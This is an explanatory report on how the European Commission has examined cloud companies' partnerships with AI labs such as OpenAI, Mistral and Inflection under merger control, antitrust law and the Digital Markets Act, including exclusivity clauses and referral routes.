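# European Commission scrutiny of cloud companies' ties to AI labs, and cloud services under the Digital Markets Act

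## Cloud companies, AI labs and the Commission's three legal tools

The European Commission enforces competition law in the European Union. Since January 2024 it has examined large cloud companies' deals with artificial intelligence (AI) labs, beginning with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet; the largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. AI labs, such as OpenAI, its American rival Anthropic and the French company Mistral, develop large AI models.

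In most of these deals, the cloud provider gives the lab money or computing without taking it over. In return, the provider receives rights such as a share of profits, a licence to use the lab's models, or a promise that the lab will buy computing only from it. Companies and regulators call these deals partnerships. The lab stays independent on paper, which makes the deals hard to review under merger rules, which were written for cases where one company gains control of another. The Commission can also use antitrust law and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets conduct rules in advance for very large digital platforms. EU lawmakers had settled all of these rules before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and none of them deals specifically with partnerships between cloud providers and AI labs.

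### What each side gets

To train a model, an AI lab runs text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Once the model is on sale, every answer it gives also takes computing. Few start-ups can pay for their own data centres. After ChatGPT's launch, Inflection, Cohere, Anthropic and Mistral all sought access to cloud computing and high-performance chips, according to The Irish Times' *EU examines Microsoft’s ties to OpenAI*. The sums have since grown. Anthropic alone arranged $517 billion of computing deals in 11 months, with suppliers including SpaceX and Google, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

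A cloud provider can cover part of this need with credits, which are prepaid rights to use its servers. Credits go toward what is likely to be the lab's largest bill. The lab can spend them only on the provider's own cloud, so an investment made in credits stays with the provider. Cash also tends to return to the provider if the lab has agreed to an exclusivity clause, a contract term that requires one party to buy from, sell to or distribute through the other alone.

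The provider may also receive a share of the lab's profit or revenue, and a licence to build the lab's models into its own products. Distribution matters to both sides. Large businesses often commit to spending a certain amount with one cloud provider, and they find it easiest to buy whatever that provider's marketplace offers. In *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (Haranas, 2026), the OpenAI executive Colleen Kapase describes the cloud companies' customers as loyal, with large budgets already committed. OpenAI (2026) announced in June 2026 that Oracle's customers would be able to use credits they had already bought from Oracle to pay for OpenAI's models.

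A cloud provider with the sole right to sell a popular model therefore has an advantage over its competitors. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models helped increase its cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). But the lab loses customers under such a deal. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April 2026 memo that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among businesses, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. Competing cloud providers are also worse off, and their customers may be too, since they must either do without the model or open an account with the provider that sells it.

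### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. In 2019 it set up a company, governed by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money but capped what they could earn. Any profit above the cap would go to the non-profit. Microsoft first invested that year.

SiliconANGLE's *EU weighing whether Microsoft-OpenAI alliance could be subject to antitrust probe* (2024) reports that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by the start of 2024. Of this, $10 billion came under a deal announced in January 2023, with a sizable part of that in Azure credits. According to a CNBC report cited in the article, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profit until it had recovered the $10 billion, and a 49% stake after that. A Microsoft spokesperson told Reuters in December 2023 that the company did not "own any portion" of OpenAI. The two accounts can be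 partly reconciled because, as The Irish Times explained, Microsoft had no traditional equity and was entitled instead to a capped share of profits. Shareholders usually have votes as well as a claim on earnings, whereas Microsoft had a claim on earnings and a contract that made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI became a public question in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him days later after Microsoft and other investors had pressed for his return. OpenAI then formed a new board and gave Microsoft an observer seat, which let its representative attend meetings but not vote. The dismissal suggests that Microsoft had weak control, since the board could remove the chief executive without its consent even though it had invested billions. But the board's quick reversal and Microsoft's new seat suggest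 that it had considerable influence. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, maintained that the relationship was "very different from an acquisition".

The companies have since rewritten the deal more than once. OpenAI relied mostly on Microsoft for chips until their exclusive arrangement loosened in January 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries*. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Microsoft's rights became a conventional stake. Microsoft (2025) put that stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's computing orders before any other supplier.

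The October agreement kept Azure as the only cloud through which most customers could reach OpenAI's models by API, the interface that lets a business connect a model to its own software. This exclusivity was to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, and an independent panel of experts confirmed it. The companies dropped the exclusivity in April 2026, announcing in a joint statement that OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells.

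Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI in June 2026, according to its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026). Under the April terms, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products normally appear first on Azure. It also keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. As of late 2026, OpenAI also sells through AWS and Oracle, and in October it announced that its most advanced models were coming to Google Cloud.

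Amazon promised OpenAI an investment of as much as $50 billion in February 2026, index.vn reports. OpenAI also enlarged a $38 billion contract that it already had with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A lab can therefore partner with competing cloud providers at the same time, which OpenAI's original deal with Microsoft did not allow.

Microsoft's accounts show how much the cloud side of such a deal can be worth. By 30 June 2026 the company had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had committed. In the year to that date it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments, which was about twice what it had paid in. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the next three months. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue for the quarter, and more than it earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. These amounts are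 revenue, not profit, because Microsoft must pay to build and run the data centres that OpenAI uses. Even so, they are a large part of what Microsoft gets from the partnership, in addition to its stake.

### Three questions for the Commission

Merger control under the EU Merger Regulation covers "concentrations", meaning mergers and lasting changes in control of a company. Control means being able to exercise decisive influence over a company through shares, contracts or other means, so a minority stake or, in principle, a contract can be enough. Companies whose turnover exceeds set thresholds must notify the Commission of a concentration and wait for its approval before completing it. The Regulation does not apply if nobody gains control, whatever the size of the investment. For Microsoft and OpenAI, the relevant facts were Microsoft's profit rights and observer seat, and OpenAI's dependence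 on Azure.

In EU antitrust law, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. An exclusivity clause can raise questions under either article. The Commission can apply either one without showing that one company has gained control of another. Article 101 covers agreements between independent companies but largely excludes those between a parent and a subsidiary it controls. A finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI therefore takes the deal out of merger review but leaves their contracts subject to Article 101.

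The drawback of antitrust law is that it is slow, because the Commission must identify the affected market and show how the conduct harms it, with no deadline for doing so. It opened its case on Google's shopping search service in 2010 and reached a decision in 2017. OpenAI and Microsoft have rewritten their contract twice within six months, so a clause could disappear long before the Commission finished assessing it.

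Under the DMA, the Commission asks whether a service is so important a gateway between businesses and their customers that it needs standing rules. The law lists the types of service it covers, including cloud computing. The Commission designates the company behind such a service as a gatekeeper if the company meets numerical thresholds or, if the service misses them, after a market investigation. The company must then follow a fixed list of duties and prohibitions, and the Commission does not have to prove harm case by case. Designation applies to a service rather than a deal, so designating Azure would govern how Microsoft treats Azure's users in general but would not affect Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

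| Tool | Trigger | Timing | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | A lasting change of control, with turnover above set thresholds | Before the deal closes | Approval, approval with conditions, or a ban |
| Antitrust law | An agreement that restricts competition, or abuse of a dominant position | Usually after the conduct has begun; no deadline for a decision | An order to stop, binding commitments, or fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
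| DMA | Designation as a gatekeeper for a listed service | In advance; most duties apply within six months of designation | Standing conduct rules, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches |

Margrethe Vestager of Denmark was competition commissioner until the end of November 2024. Teresa Ribera of Spain succeeded her and took over merger control and antitrust. Ribera shares responsibility for the DMA with Henna Virkkunen of Finland, the commissioner for digital policy, because the competition and digital departments enforce it together.

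### The announcement of 9 January 2024

In December 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority asked for views on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, including the recent changes in OpenAI's governance, amounted to a merger under British law. The US Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly making preliminary inquiries. The European Commission followed on 9 January 2024 with a press release, *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024), which mentioned the Microsoft deal in a single sentence near the end.

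Most of the text concerned two public calls for contributions, one on virtual worlds and the other on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request). Anyone could write in by 11 March 2024 about the state of competition in these markets and how competition law could help keep them open. The Commission also sent requests for information, which are formal letters asking for answers and documents, to several large digital companies it did not name. It said it might hold a workshop in the second quarter of the year.

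The Commission then disclosed that it was examining some of the agreements between large digital companies and generative AI developers to see how these partnerships affected the market. It named no companies and cited no Treaty article, but such inquiries can lead to antitrust cases. Responses to the call on generative AI later informed the Commission's thinking on partnership terms.

In January 2024, the Commission also announced that it was "checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI might be reviewable under the EU Merger Regulation". This was a preliminary step, because the Commission must establish that there is a merger to review before it can ask whether the merger harms competition. Some of the press, including SiliconANGLE, took it for the prelude to an antitrust probe. The announcement did not mention the DMA, under which the Commission opened investigations of AWS and Azure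 in November 2025.

Vestager travelled to Silicon Valley the same week, and her office said she would meet senior people at OpenAI. In the press release she promised to monitor AI partnerships closely so that they would not "unduly distort market dynamics". The merger check produced the first result. Within six months the Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI.

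## Deciding whether a stake in an AI lab is a merger

Three articles of the Merger Regulation determine whether the Commission can review a deal. Article 3 defines a concentration, Article 1 sets the turnover thresholds above which a concentration goes to the Commission, and Article 22 lets member states refer some smaller ones. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did not qualify as a concentration under Article 3. The Commission considered Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another American AI lab, to be a concentration, but the turnover was below the Article 1 thresholds and the attempt to refer the deal under Article 22 failed.

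### Control, turnover and referral

Control means decisive influence over a company, which in practice is the power to determine or block its strategic decisions. The Commission does not have to show that the acquirer has ever used this power. The acquirer also does not have to buy the whole company, because a group of assets with its own position in a market can count as part of a company.

The Commission described the evidence it looks for in a 2008 notice on its jurisdiction:

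- Votes: a majority normally gives control. A minority shareholder can also have it if the other shares are so widely scattered that it can expect to win most votes at shareholders' meetings.
- Vetoes: a shareholder that can block the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers has decisive influence, even if it cannot impose decisions of its own. Vetoes that merely protect an investor's money, such as one over winding up the company, do not count.
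- Board seats: the right to appoint more than half of the board points to control. A single seat usually does not.
- Economic dependence: in exceptional cases a very important long-term supply contract, or credit from a supplier, can amount to control if structural links between the companies accompany it.

If there is a concentration, the Commission then checks the companies' turnover. The main thresholds are a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and an EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two companies. An alternative set, for deals spread over several countries, requires more than €2.5 billion combined worldwide and more than €100 million in the EU for each of at least two companies. In each of at least three member states, the companies must also have more than €100 million combined, and at least two of them must have more than €25 million each. Neither set applies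 if every company earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

When one company takes sole control of another, the thresholds apply to the turnovers of the buyer and the target, so Microsoft's size alone cannot satisfy them. The price of the deal doesn't count, even though investors may value an AI lab at billions of euros before it sells much in Europe.

Under Article 22, a member state can ask the Commission to examine a concentration that falls below the EU thresholds if it affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition on that state's territory. Lawmakers included the procedure mainly for countries that had no merger control of their own. From 2021 the Commission also encouraged requests from countries that had merger control when a deal fell below their national thresholds.

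### Microsoft and OpenAI

Vestager said in a speech on 28 June 2024, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), that the investment agreement of January 2023 and Altman's dismissal and return that November prompted the Commission's check. Microsoft received its observer seat after Altman's return.

ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI ‘partnership’ merger inquiry* (2024) argues in detail that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nine other organisations signed it, including the Mozilla Foundation and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The groups pointed out that Microsoft, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could keep its cloud competitors from doing business with the lab. Microsoft also appeared to have privileged access to OpenAI's technology, and its observer could learn about development plans at board meetings. During the November crisis, Microsoft had offered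 jobs to Altman and every other OpenAI employee, which in the groups' view effectively forced the board to back down. They urged the Commission to examine how the relationship worked in practice as well as the contracts.

In the terms of the 2008 notice, this argument rests mainly on OpenAI's economic dependence on Azure, with Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits as a further link between the companies. The November crisis added an example, because Microsoft's wishes prevailed over the board's on the choice of chief executive.

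The argument that Microsoft did not control OpenAI is based on OpenAI's governance. Microsoft had no vote on the non-profit's board, and its share of the profits gave it no right to make decisions. The full contracts were not public, so outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft held vetoes that would have given it control.

The November crisis is also weaker evidence of control than it first appears. Microsoft had leverage largely because it could hire OpenAI's staff if they left. Another wealthy technology company could have made a similar offer, and the offer did not give Microsoft a lasting right to choose OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI's dependence on Azure lasted longer, but a supplier that is hard to replace cannot necessarily decide what its customer develops or sells. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, because it was building the lab's models into its own products.

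Germany's Federal Cartel Office had already examined the relationship under a lower standard. According to ARTICLE 19, the office concluded in September 2023 that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence over OpenAI as early as 2019. However, Microsoft did not have to notify the office of the investment because it did not meet Germany's transaction-value threshold. The German finding does not establish that Microsoft had decisive influence under EU law.

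The Commission's conclusion reached the press before Vestager announced it. *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024) reported on 18 April 2024 that there would be no formal investigation. People familiar with the matter said the Commission had decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. A spokesperson said only that the Commission first had to find a "change of control on a lasting basis" before it could examine competition concerns.

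In her June speech, Vestager said the key question was whether Microsoft had acquired lasting control over OpenAI, and she confirmed that the Commission had concluded after a thorough review that it had not. She warned that a company must not use a partnership as a "disguise" for gaining control of its partner. She did not explain how the Commission had weighed OpenAI's dependence on Azure against Microsoft's lack of votes, so other cloud providers and labs could not tell from her speech how much dependence would amount to control. She added that the Commission would keep monitoring the two companies, and she announced further antitrust questions about exclusivity clauses.

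Even if the Commission had found control, it might not have reviewed the deal. The thresholds use turnover from the last audited financial year, which for a deal in January 2023 would have been 2022 at the latest. OpenAI did not begin charging for ChatGPT until February 2023, so its EU turnover was very probably far below €100 million. In that case, the Commission would have needed a referral from a member state. Any review would also most likely have ended in approval. The Commission has approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed over the past ten years, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026), although most of those were routine deals.

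The June 2024 conclusion applied to the partnership as it then stood. On the public facts, the argument that Microsoft controls OpenAI is weaker now. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, and OpenAI buys computing from several of Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. Microsoft did exchange its profit rights for shares in October 2025, and shares are more conventional evidence of control.

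### Mistral and Inflection

Microsoft announced its partnership with the French lab Mistral on 26 February 2024. It would invest €15 million, which would convert into shares in Mistral's next funding round, and offer Mistral's models on Azure. A Commission spokesperson said the next day that the Commission had received a copy of the agreement and would analyse it. The analysis was part of the wider examination of AI partnerships that the Commission had announced in January.

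Investors had valued Mistral at about €2 billion in December 2023, so Microsoft's money would buy less than 1% of the company. A stake that small could not give Microsoft decisive influence without unusual contractual rights. Vestager did not mention Mistral when she announced the result on OpenAI four months later.

On 19 March 2024, three weeks after the Mistral announcement, Microsoft said it was hiring two of Inflection's co-founders to work on its Copilot assistant and other consumer AI products. It also offered jobs to most of the remaining staff and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. PYMNTS puts the value of the arrangement at $650 million. Lawyers call this kind of deal an "acqui-hire", because the buyer takes on a company's team instead of buying the company. Inflection continued to exist and said it would change its business to an AI studio.

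The Commission decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a concentration, even though Microsoft bought no controlling stake. In a statement of 18 September 2024, which IEU Monitoring (2024) republished, it reasoned that Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for AI models and chatbots, and that Inflection was leaving those activities. It therefore considered the deal a structural change in the market. OpenAI, by contrast, remained in business with its own staff and products after each of Microsoft's investments.

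| Question | Microsoft and Mistral | Microsoft and Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| What did Microsoft get? | The prospect of a stake below 1%, and Mistral's models on Azure | Two co-founders, most of the staff and a non-exclusive licence |
| Was there a lasting change of control (Article 3)? | Very unlikely, given the size of the stake | Yes, in the Commission's view |
| Did turnover meet the thresholds (Article 1)? | Very unlikely; Mistral was less than a year old | No |
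| Could a member state refer the deal (Article 22)? | Not without a concentration | Seven states asked, then withdrew |
| What did the Commission do? | Said in February 2024 that it would analyse the agreement | Closed the procedure without a decision |

The Inflection deal did not meet the EU thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. In July 2024 the Commission concluded that the deal met the conditions for a referral and invited member states to send one. Seven did, including the Netherlands, whose competition authority, ACM, was concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant, leaving consumers and businesses with fewer options and weakening innovation in AI chatbots.

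A case about Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, then ended the procedure. Illumina had bought Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in the EU. The Commission reviewed the deal on referral from member states that could not review it under their own laws, and later prohibited it. According to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024), critics called this use of Article 22 overreach, while the Commission defended it as a way to stop "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a start-up to shut it down.

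On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction over Illumina's acquisition of Grail. The judgment overturned the Commission's policy of accepting referrals from national authorities that lacked jurisdiction, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* (2024). ACM had no power to examine acquisitions below the Dutch thresholds, so it withdrew its request. The other six states did the same, one day before the Commission's deadline to decide whether to take the case. The Commission therefore never assessed whether the Inflection deal harmed competition.

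Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined all three Microsoft deals under a test that is easier to meet than control. It can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's commercial policy, which can come from a shareholding of 25% or sometimes less. Even so, the CMA decided in May 2024 that the Mistral partnership did not qualify. In March 2025 it decided the same about OpenAI, finding that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 and had not since gained control. The 2019 investment was by then too old to review, so the CMA could have used the lower test only if it had acted at the time. The CMA did treat the Inflection hiring as a merger, but cleared it on 4 September 2024 (CMA, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). That clearance suggests the Commission might also have approved the deal if it had kept the case.

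### What could catch such deals now

Some national authorities can "call in" a deal, which means demanding notification even if the companies' turnover is below the usual thresholds. The Commission maintains that these authorities can also refer such deals to it under Article 22, because they have the power to review them. Nine member states had call-in powers by June 2026, according to Weil's *Catch Me If You Can Part II*: Cyprus, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovakia were considering proposals to introduce or extend them.

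The Commission has already used this route for an AI deal. Nvidia, the American chip company, agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli developer of software for managing AI chips. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* notes that Run:ai's revenue was negligible. Italy still called the deal in and referred it to the Commission, which approved it without conditions. Nvidia challenged the referral in court anyway. According to the case notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Nvidia argues that Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers" cannot support a referral after the Illumina judgment.

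The EU's General Court heard the case in March 2026 and had not ruled by early June. The Commission had accepted no further referrals of this kind in the 18 months after Run:ai, Weil reports. A ruling for Nvidia could remove the most direct way for the Commission to review a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection. In the meantime, the 27 national authorities and the Commission's competition department have continued to support call-in powers, endorsing them in a joint statement on 23 June 2026, according to CMS's *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms*. Willkie's *European Competition Network issues joint statement on merger call-in mechanisms* (2026) explains that the powers' targets include purchases of start-ups and that national authorities are to use them case by case.

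Another possible route is through Luxembourg, the only member state without merger control. In July 2025 the General Court confirmed that such a state can still refer deals to the Commission. But Luxembourg's authority has shown no interest in referring deals without a clear local connection, and the country plans to introduce merger control, which would close the route. A referral can also fail because it comes too late. In 2026 the Commission refused Portugal's referral of a deal involving an airport baggage company because the buyer had completed most of it about a year earlier.

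None of these routes solves the problem that arose with OpenAI. A member state can refer only a concentration, so the Commission must still find a lasting change of control. Call-in powers help when a business with little turnover changes hands, as with Inflection, but they do not bring a partnership under EU merger control if the lab remains independent.

Authorities can also challenge some completed mergers under antitrust law. In its 2023 Towercast judgment, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could treat an unreviewed merger as an abuse of dominance. France imposed the first fine on this basis in November 2025, when it fined the medical-booking company Doctolib €50,000 for buying a competitor in 2018. To use this route against a cloud provider, an authority would have to show that the provider was already dominant and that the acquisition itself was abusive. A large market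 share in cloud computing would not prove dominance in AI models.

The DMA helps the Commission find deals that the turnover thresholds miss. Under Article 14, a gatekeeper must inform the Commission of any planned concentration in which the target provides digital services or enables the collection of data, whatever the target's turnover. The Commission passes the information to national authorities, which can use it to request a referral. The duty already applies to Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, which have been gatekeepers since September 2023 because of services other than cloud computing.

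Gatekeepers reported 36 acquisitions in 2025, more than double the previous year's number, according to *Rise in Big Tech deal submissions shows prevalence of AI transactions* (Boyce, 2026). The Commission said AI deals were prevalent among them and again noted that gatekeepers were acqui-hiring staff from start-ups. But Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act uses the Merger Regulation's definition of a concentration, so a gatekeeper that considers its partnership with a lab to fall short of control has no duty to report it. Reporting a deal also does not by itself give the Commission the power to review it.

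The Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026 for deals notified from January 2027. They include its first guidance on killer acquisitions, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). They also introduce an "Innovation Shield" to reassure innovative start-ups and their investors about mergers that raise no competition concerns. EUbusiness' list of the main changes does not mention partnerships or staff hires. PYMNTS reports that Olivier Guersent, a former head of the Commission's competition department, argued that merger assessments should treat a workforce as an asset. His argument fits the Commission's approach to Inflection.

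The guidelines could affect how the Commission judges an AI deal that it has the power to review. They do not extend that power, because they only explain how the Commission assesses a merger's effects under the existing Merger Regulation. Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission issues new draft merger control guidelines, launches public consultation* (2026) noted when the draft appeared in April that the Regulation itself was not under review.

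## Testing partnership terms under antitrust law

The Commission found that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, but it could still examine the companies' contract under antitrust law. It had been gathering evidence since January 2024 through calls for contributions and requests for information.

### The calls for contributions

The European Commission's *Competition in Virtual Worlds and Generative AI* invited anyone to answer 12 questions about generative AI between 9 January and 11 March 2024. The Commission asked what a company needs to build an AI system and what keeps newcomers out. Two questions concerned the cloud companies more directly: whether companies that sell several components of AI systems have an advantage over others, and why large companies invest in small AI developers and how this affects competition. The Commission also asked whether its antitrust concepts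 and methods of investigation needed to change.

*Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), a policy brief by three officials of the Commission's competition department, reports about 120 responses to the Commission's call for contributions on generative AI, most of them from companies or business representatives. A parallel call on virtual worlds, which are immersive digital environments for work or play, drew just over 50. Respondents to that call were mainly concerned that companies such as Meta, which sells headsets and runs the app store for them, could shut out competitors.

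The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argued against early intervention in its *Comments to the European Commission’s Directorate General for Competition on Virtual Worlds*, which found no evidence of significant barriers to entry in generative AI. ITIF estimated that training GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, took 25,000 chips and would have cost less than $50 million at rental prices, which a serious entrant could afford. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had all built leading models without a social network's user data, and Mistral had done so with fewer than 50 employees. In ITIF's view, partnerships gave small labs the resources to grow, and authorities should act only on specific evidence of conduct that harms consumers.

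The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research organisation, and seven other groups asked for early action. They called the partnerships "lopsided" and argued that both sides would compete less, because a lab that competed too hard with its cloud provider would risk losing the provider's funding and computing power, and the provider would not want to damage its own investment. They thought regulators' hesitation had let a few companies take over earlier digital markets, and that waiting for harm to occur would again mean acting too late. They wanted the Commission to use Articles 101 and 102 aggressively and to gain a new power to investigate and remedy problems across a whole market. They also asked for a DMA investigation of cloud services, which the Commission opened 20 months later. The Future of Life Institute's *Competition in Generative AI* (2024) argued that the dominance of large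 technology companies could also worsen systemic risks from AI.

All three labs in ITIF's examples had a large cloud company behind them, so their success shows that a lab can enter the market with such a partner, not that it can enter without one. The cost estimate also leaves out research, salaries and the computing needed to run a model once it is on sale. Anthropic's recent computing deals suggest how far the cost of competing has risen since. But the groups' fear that labs would stay tied to one provider has not come true for OpenAI, which now uses several.

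### The workshop and Vestager's speech

The Commission discussed the responses at a workshop on 28 June 2024. According to Vandenborre, in *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*, the panel on generative AI agreed that start-ups need partnerships and that authorities should regard them as good for competition. The panellists warned that too much enforcement might discourage large companies from forming more partnerships. Two of the four speakers were lawyers, one for Google and one for Mistral. Google sells computing to AI labs, and Mistral had announced its partnership with Microsoft four months earlier, so both companies had an interest in the panel's conclusion. Benoît Cœuré, president of the French competition authority, expected such investments as the industry grew, but thought that some could weaken competition or lock companies in. He also thought that antitrust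 rules might apply where merger control did not.

Vestager took a position between the two in her closing speech, which IEU Monitoring republished. She said the Commission generally considered partnerships with small AI developers pro-competitive because they give those developers the means to build AI systems, but that exclusivity rights could help large companies entrench their position. She was harsher about Big Tech in general, saying that search, e-commerce and social networks were already "almost monopolized", so regulators could not treat AI as a fresh start, as they had treated the early internet. She feared that large companies would use their power in one market to gain power in another by bundling products, denying AI competitors essential resources or preventing customers from switching.

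Vestager then said that in March the Commission had sent formal requests for information under its antitrust rules to several companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok. After reading the replies, it was sending a further request about the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, to find out whether certain exclusivity clauses could harm competitors. It was also asking about Google's arrangement to pre-install a small AI model, Gemini Nano, on some Samsung phones. She mentioned other preliminary antitrust investigations in AI markets without naming their targets.

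She did not say who would receive the questions about OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission was asking Microsoft's competitors about OpenAI's exclusive use of Azure. They were well placed to answer because they would know what business they had lost because of the clauses. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, noted that such questions could lead to a formal investigation and eventually to orders and fines. At this stage, the Commission had not accused anyone of breaking the law.

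### How control of an input can shut out competitors

The officials' policy brief, published in September 2024, explains the concerns of the Commission's staff in more detail. It does not bind the Commission, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024) states that the brief does not represent the Commission's position.

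Kowalski and colleagues begin with the chips, cloud capacity, text and skilled staff that AI labs need. At the end of 2023, buyers waited nearly 12 months for Nvidia's H100, a chip that many labs used. By the time of the brief, the wait had fallen to three or four months, but each chip could still cost $30,000 to $40,000, and a lab needs thousands. Cloud capacity was also expensive. Publishers charged so much for high-quality text that start-ups without a rich backer struggled to pay. Large companies could also outbid smaller ones for the few people with the right skills.

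A company that controls one of these inputs and also sells AI models has a reason to keep the input from competing labs. If a cloud provider refuses to rent chips to a lab, or charges it more than other customers, and the lab cannot find similar capacity elsewhere, the lab must train its next model later or make it smaller. Some of its customers then move to the provider's own model. With fewer good alternatives on the market, the provider can raise its prices or take longer to improve its product. This strategy, which competition lawyers call foreclosure, works only if the input is hard to replace.

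A provider can achieve much the same effect as refusing to supply through a "margin squeeze", in which it charges the lab a high price for computing and sells its own model so cheaply that the lab cannot match the price without making a loss. AI labs may be especially exposed to this because they pay for computing every time a model answers a question, whereas most online services cost little to provide to one more user.

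The same reasoning applies to data and staff. A dominant company might buy exclusive rights to the best source of data in a specialised field, leaving other labs unable to train a good model for that field. It might also hire most of a competitor's experts. But respondents did not report widespread use of non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor, and the officials thought the market for AI talent was still dynamic.

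A partnership can have similar effects even if the cloud provider has no model of its own. The provider may reserve scarce capacity for its partner and leave other labs with worse terms. If the partner sells its models only through that provider, customers may leave competing clouds to get them. Cloud credits, discounts for committed spending and software that does not work well elsewhere may then make it hard to switch back. Where the provider and the lab both sell AI services, as Microsoft and OpenAI do, they may also compete less with each other or learn too much about each other's plans.

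The officials also list benefits that the Commission should weigh against these risks. Partners may combine their skills to make a product that neither would have made alone. They may spread technical knowledge that leads to further innovation, or reduce costs and dependence when an input is scarce. Kowalski and colleagues accept that investments in small labs can be pro-competitive when they do not grant exclusivity, so exclusivity is the term that most needs justification.

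### An exclusivity clause under Articles 101 and 102

A lab might agree to buy all its computing from one cloud provider for ten years and to sell its models through no other cloud. Microsoft's original deal with OpenAI had similar terms, although OpenAI also sold directly to customers. The Commission would have to assess such an agreement in the following steps.

| Step | Article 101 | Article 102 |
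|---|---|---|
| Market | Define the markets for computing and AI models that the clause affects | Define the market in which the provider or the lab may be dominant, and any other market the clause affects |
| Market power | Show enough power for the clause to have an appreciable effect | Show dominance, meaning the power to act largely independently of competitors and customers |
| Foreclosure | Show that the clause closes off a significant part of the market to competitors | Show that the clause is capable of excluding competitors |
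| Justification | The companies must show that consumers share in the benefits, that the clause is indispensable to them and that enough competition remains | The dominant company must show an objective need for the clause, or benefits that outweigh the harm |

When an AI lab promises to buy computing from only one cloud provider, other providers lose one customer. If the lab accounts for 5% of all demand for AI computing, they can still compete for the other 95%, and the promise probably does little harm. If it accounts for 40%, they may struggle to reach the scale they need. The promise does not stop other labs from renting computing from the same provider, so the Commission would need separate evidence that the provider was turning them away.

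The selling promise deprives other cloud providers of a product, and the harm depends on whether their customers would accept another lab's model instead. The Commission could look for businesses that changed cloud provider, or opened a second account, to get the model. Sales figures alone might mislead it because many labs were not yet earning much from their models. Kowalski and colleagues suggest also measuring the number of users, the number of computing requests or how much text is processed.

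Under Article 101, the companies might first try to rely on an EU regulation that exempts many agreements between suppliers and buyers if neither has more than 30% of the relevant market. The exemption does not cover buying promises of this kind that last longer than five years, so the ten-year promise would not qualify, whatever the companies' market shares. The Commission would then have to assess the promise's effects, because falling outside the exemption does not automatically make it illegal.

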